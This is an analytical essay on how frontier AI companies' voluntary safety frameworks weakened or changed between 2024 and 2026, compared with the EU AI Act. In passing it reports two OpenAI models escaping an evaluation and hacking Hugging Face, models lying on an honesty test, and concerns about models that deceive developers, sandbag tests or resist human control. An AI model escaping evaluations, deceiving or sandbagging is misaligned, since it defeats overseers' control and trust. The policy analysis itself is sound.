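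Anthropic made that revision after a year in which it had broken some of its own rules. It disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, which could have made a model look less capable than it was. It judged the resulting risk minimal. It then doubled the permitted interval between evaluations because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The reason is believable and the admission was unusually candid, but the episode also shows how a company can deal with a breach by changing the rule.

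In May 2025 Anthropic said its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went much further. The company gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and the strictest protections would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. The rewrite changed protection against theft by hostile states from a future requirement for Anthropic to a recommendation for the whole industry.

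Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace its entire research staff, but cannot protect it from a foreign intelligence service. A rival with weaker security is two months behind. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the escape clause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make a convincing case for safety, it also promises to delay until it matches their protections. Neither condition applies here, so Anthropic could go ahead.

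Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning. If the comparison with its rival played a major part in the decision, the report would need approval from both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. In April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it may also choose to pause, but it has not promised to. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not depend on what competitors did.

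According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also accept Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

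The new risk reports are an improvement because they also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model could automate the company's research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Later revisions strengthened some of the reporting rules and weakened others. In April 2026 the trust gained the right to demand an outside review. In July Anthropic replaced its promise to show the unredacted reports to every regular employee with a promise to show them to at least 200 people. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

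### OpenAI and the clause on rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but might now release one with "critical risk" if a rival had released something similar. The comparison is slightly misleading because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the labels "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what a model can do before safeguards. A "High" model with good enough safeguards might also have met the old limit.

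OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces a duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and presents this as a stronger requirement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagrees, though it praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It objects that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism, because two companies could follow the same text and accept very different levels of risk.

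The clause on rivals applies if OpenAI can confirm that another developer has developed or released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own, provided that it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

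The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 65 per cent and still satisfy it. The first condition is the main limit, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. The clause is narrower in one respect than Anthropic's of October 2024. It applies only if a rival already has such a system, while Anthropic's also covered a rival that was about to have one.

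OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and now handles it through its usage policies and misuse monitoring. The framework now prioritizes risks that are measurable, severe, new, plausible, and either immediate or irreversible. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria cover only specific dangers already identified. OpenAI has a second list of risks for further research, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, but these do not lead to the same safeguards.

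### The first "Critical" model

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached "Critical", the level for the most dangerous models, until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This rule was first tested in August 2026, weeks after two OpenAI models had escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Much of the work on Astra also stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued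 under the new controls.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, and less than four weeks after its first determination, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

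These measures are better evidence of a working safety framework than most published reports, because they were expensive and delayed research. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the halt rule. It could argue that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required, and that it stopped anything that did not meet them. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

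There was also a dispute about who was applying the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul summit. In the February 2025 revision, it added recommended security levels and a procedure for models that might deceive their developers. It also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society if only one company uses them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own retreat a year later. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its treatment of models that might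 resist human control.

Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and to stop developing one that reached "critical", until it had reduced the risk. This was a new written duty for Meta, so it counts as a stronger commitment. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set a demanding test for "critical".

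The companies have also borrowed from one another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credited Meta with helping inspire its criteria for choosing risks, and compared its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's. Ideas can therefore spread between companies without a law, though the clauses on competitors spread too.

xAI set the clearest rule. In August 2025 it said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 per cent of the time, just inside the limit. The lower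 rate might reflect a more honest model or one tuned to the test.

xAI's number made the problem easy to see, whereas nobody can calculate whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

### Late and missing model reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the first model card for it, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. Critics found the card too short to show whether Google had followed its safety framework. Google published a longer report at the end of April.

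In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and had labelled the March version "experimental". The dispute was largely about whether an experimental release counted as a release. The model was already available to the public, so the label did not affect anyone's ability to misuse it.

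Other companies had similar lapses in the same year. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool three weeks before publishing the safety report. It published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Most of these reports eventually appeared, so companies seem to feel obliged to publish but not to publish on time. A late report is much less useful because nobody outside the company can object before the model is in use.

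The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and the institute averages the grades.

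| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | D |

No company's grade fell during a year in which Canada's bill died and Trump revoked Biden's order. This is weak evidence against a general collapse in safety practices, because the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. In December 2025, the panel gave every company a D or lower for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades do not cover Anthropic's rewrite or anything else that happened in 2026.

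### The European comparison

The European Union is the main place where the expected law survived. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, and that the Act covers more kinds of harm than any American state law.

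The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must obey the same law but find their own way to prove compliance. A company that leaves the code is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that left a voluntary code in Canada would have no such legal duty.

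Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta already had the lowest grade in the 2024 safety index, so any later gap between it and the signatories would not show that signing made a difference.

A signatory with a systemic-risk model has to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. Before selling the model in Europe, it must also send the office a report on the model's risks. It has to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, a condition similar to the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge its judgement.

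OpenAI's documents give the best evidence that the law changed what companies wrote. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework for complying with California's law and the European code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI decides whether risks are acceptable and sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the same four risks named in the European code. Manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework 13 months earlier. California's law does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the European code is the likelier reason OpenAI included it. Google added a manipulation threshold two months after the code came out, which fits the same explanation, though Google had been studying the subject for longer.

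Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework differ in a similar way. The 2026 policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or includes cyberattacks among the capabilities that Anthropic assesses under it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain these removals. Anthropic's compliance framework, written for California's law, does cover these subjects. The law seems to have kept topics in the companies' documents after the companies dropped them from their voluntary policies, but this is little evidence of how thoroughly the companies test for these risks.

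Having two frameworks can also weaken a promise's legal backing. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If a court treated only the newer document as OpenAI's legal framework, any duty found only in the older one would be voluntary again. The rule on halting Critical models might be one such duty.

The EU has also faced pressure to retreat. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but keep the main duties on developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so Europe provides better evidence about what companies write for a regulator than about how they respond when it intervenes.

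### Did the frameworks weaken because bills failed?

Some of the dates seem to support this explanation. Anthropic widened its escape clause 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Google added its clause about other developers 15 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, and OpenAI followed ten weeks after Google. Anthropic dropped the pause twelve weeks after Australia abandoned its guardrails.

But AI regulation suffered setbacks so often that a revision could easily follow one by chance. Between the veto of SB 1047 and Anthropic's rewrite, about 60 per cent of the days fell within four months of the veto, the end of Canada's bill, Trump's revocation or Australia's decision. Companies also spend months drafting these documents, so a gap of two weeks is probably too short for a setback to have caused the change. Meta published its first framework two weeks after the revocation, but the Seoul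 deadline explains that timing much better.

The timing of Anthropic's largest retreat also counts against this theory. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when its framework had more legal backing than ever before and the threat of regulation in California remained.

The dates of these changes match rising capabilities more closely. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. On 10 February 2026 it said that its newest model did not cross the threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. Commitments are easier to make when their conditions are years away,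 and the companies reconsidered theirs as those conditions approached.

Competition explains the content of several changes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all added or widened clauses about other developers between October 2024 and April 2025. Rivals were catching up, which gave the companies a reason to make these changes whether or not a bill failed.

The lack of laws may still have mattered in a way that the usual models of regulatory threat leave out. Those models assume that a company makes promises to avoid a law, but Anthropic had hoped that governments would require every company to adopt the most expensive protections once models became dangerous enough. Without such a law, Anthropic would have to pay for them while its competitors did not. In the earlier model's terms, the failure of legislation both lowered p, the chance of a law, and raised V, the cost of keeping the promise. Anthropic's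 stated reasons support this account, though a company has an obvious motive to blame politicians for a decision that also helps it commercially.

OpenAI reached its highest threshold with Astra and tightened its safeguards, which complicates the explanation based on capabilities. By then OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, California's law was in force, and the US government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI said its measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The dates cannot show which of these pressures mattered most, or whether OpenAI would have done the same without any of them.
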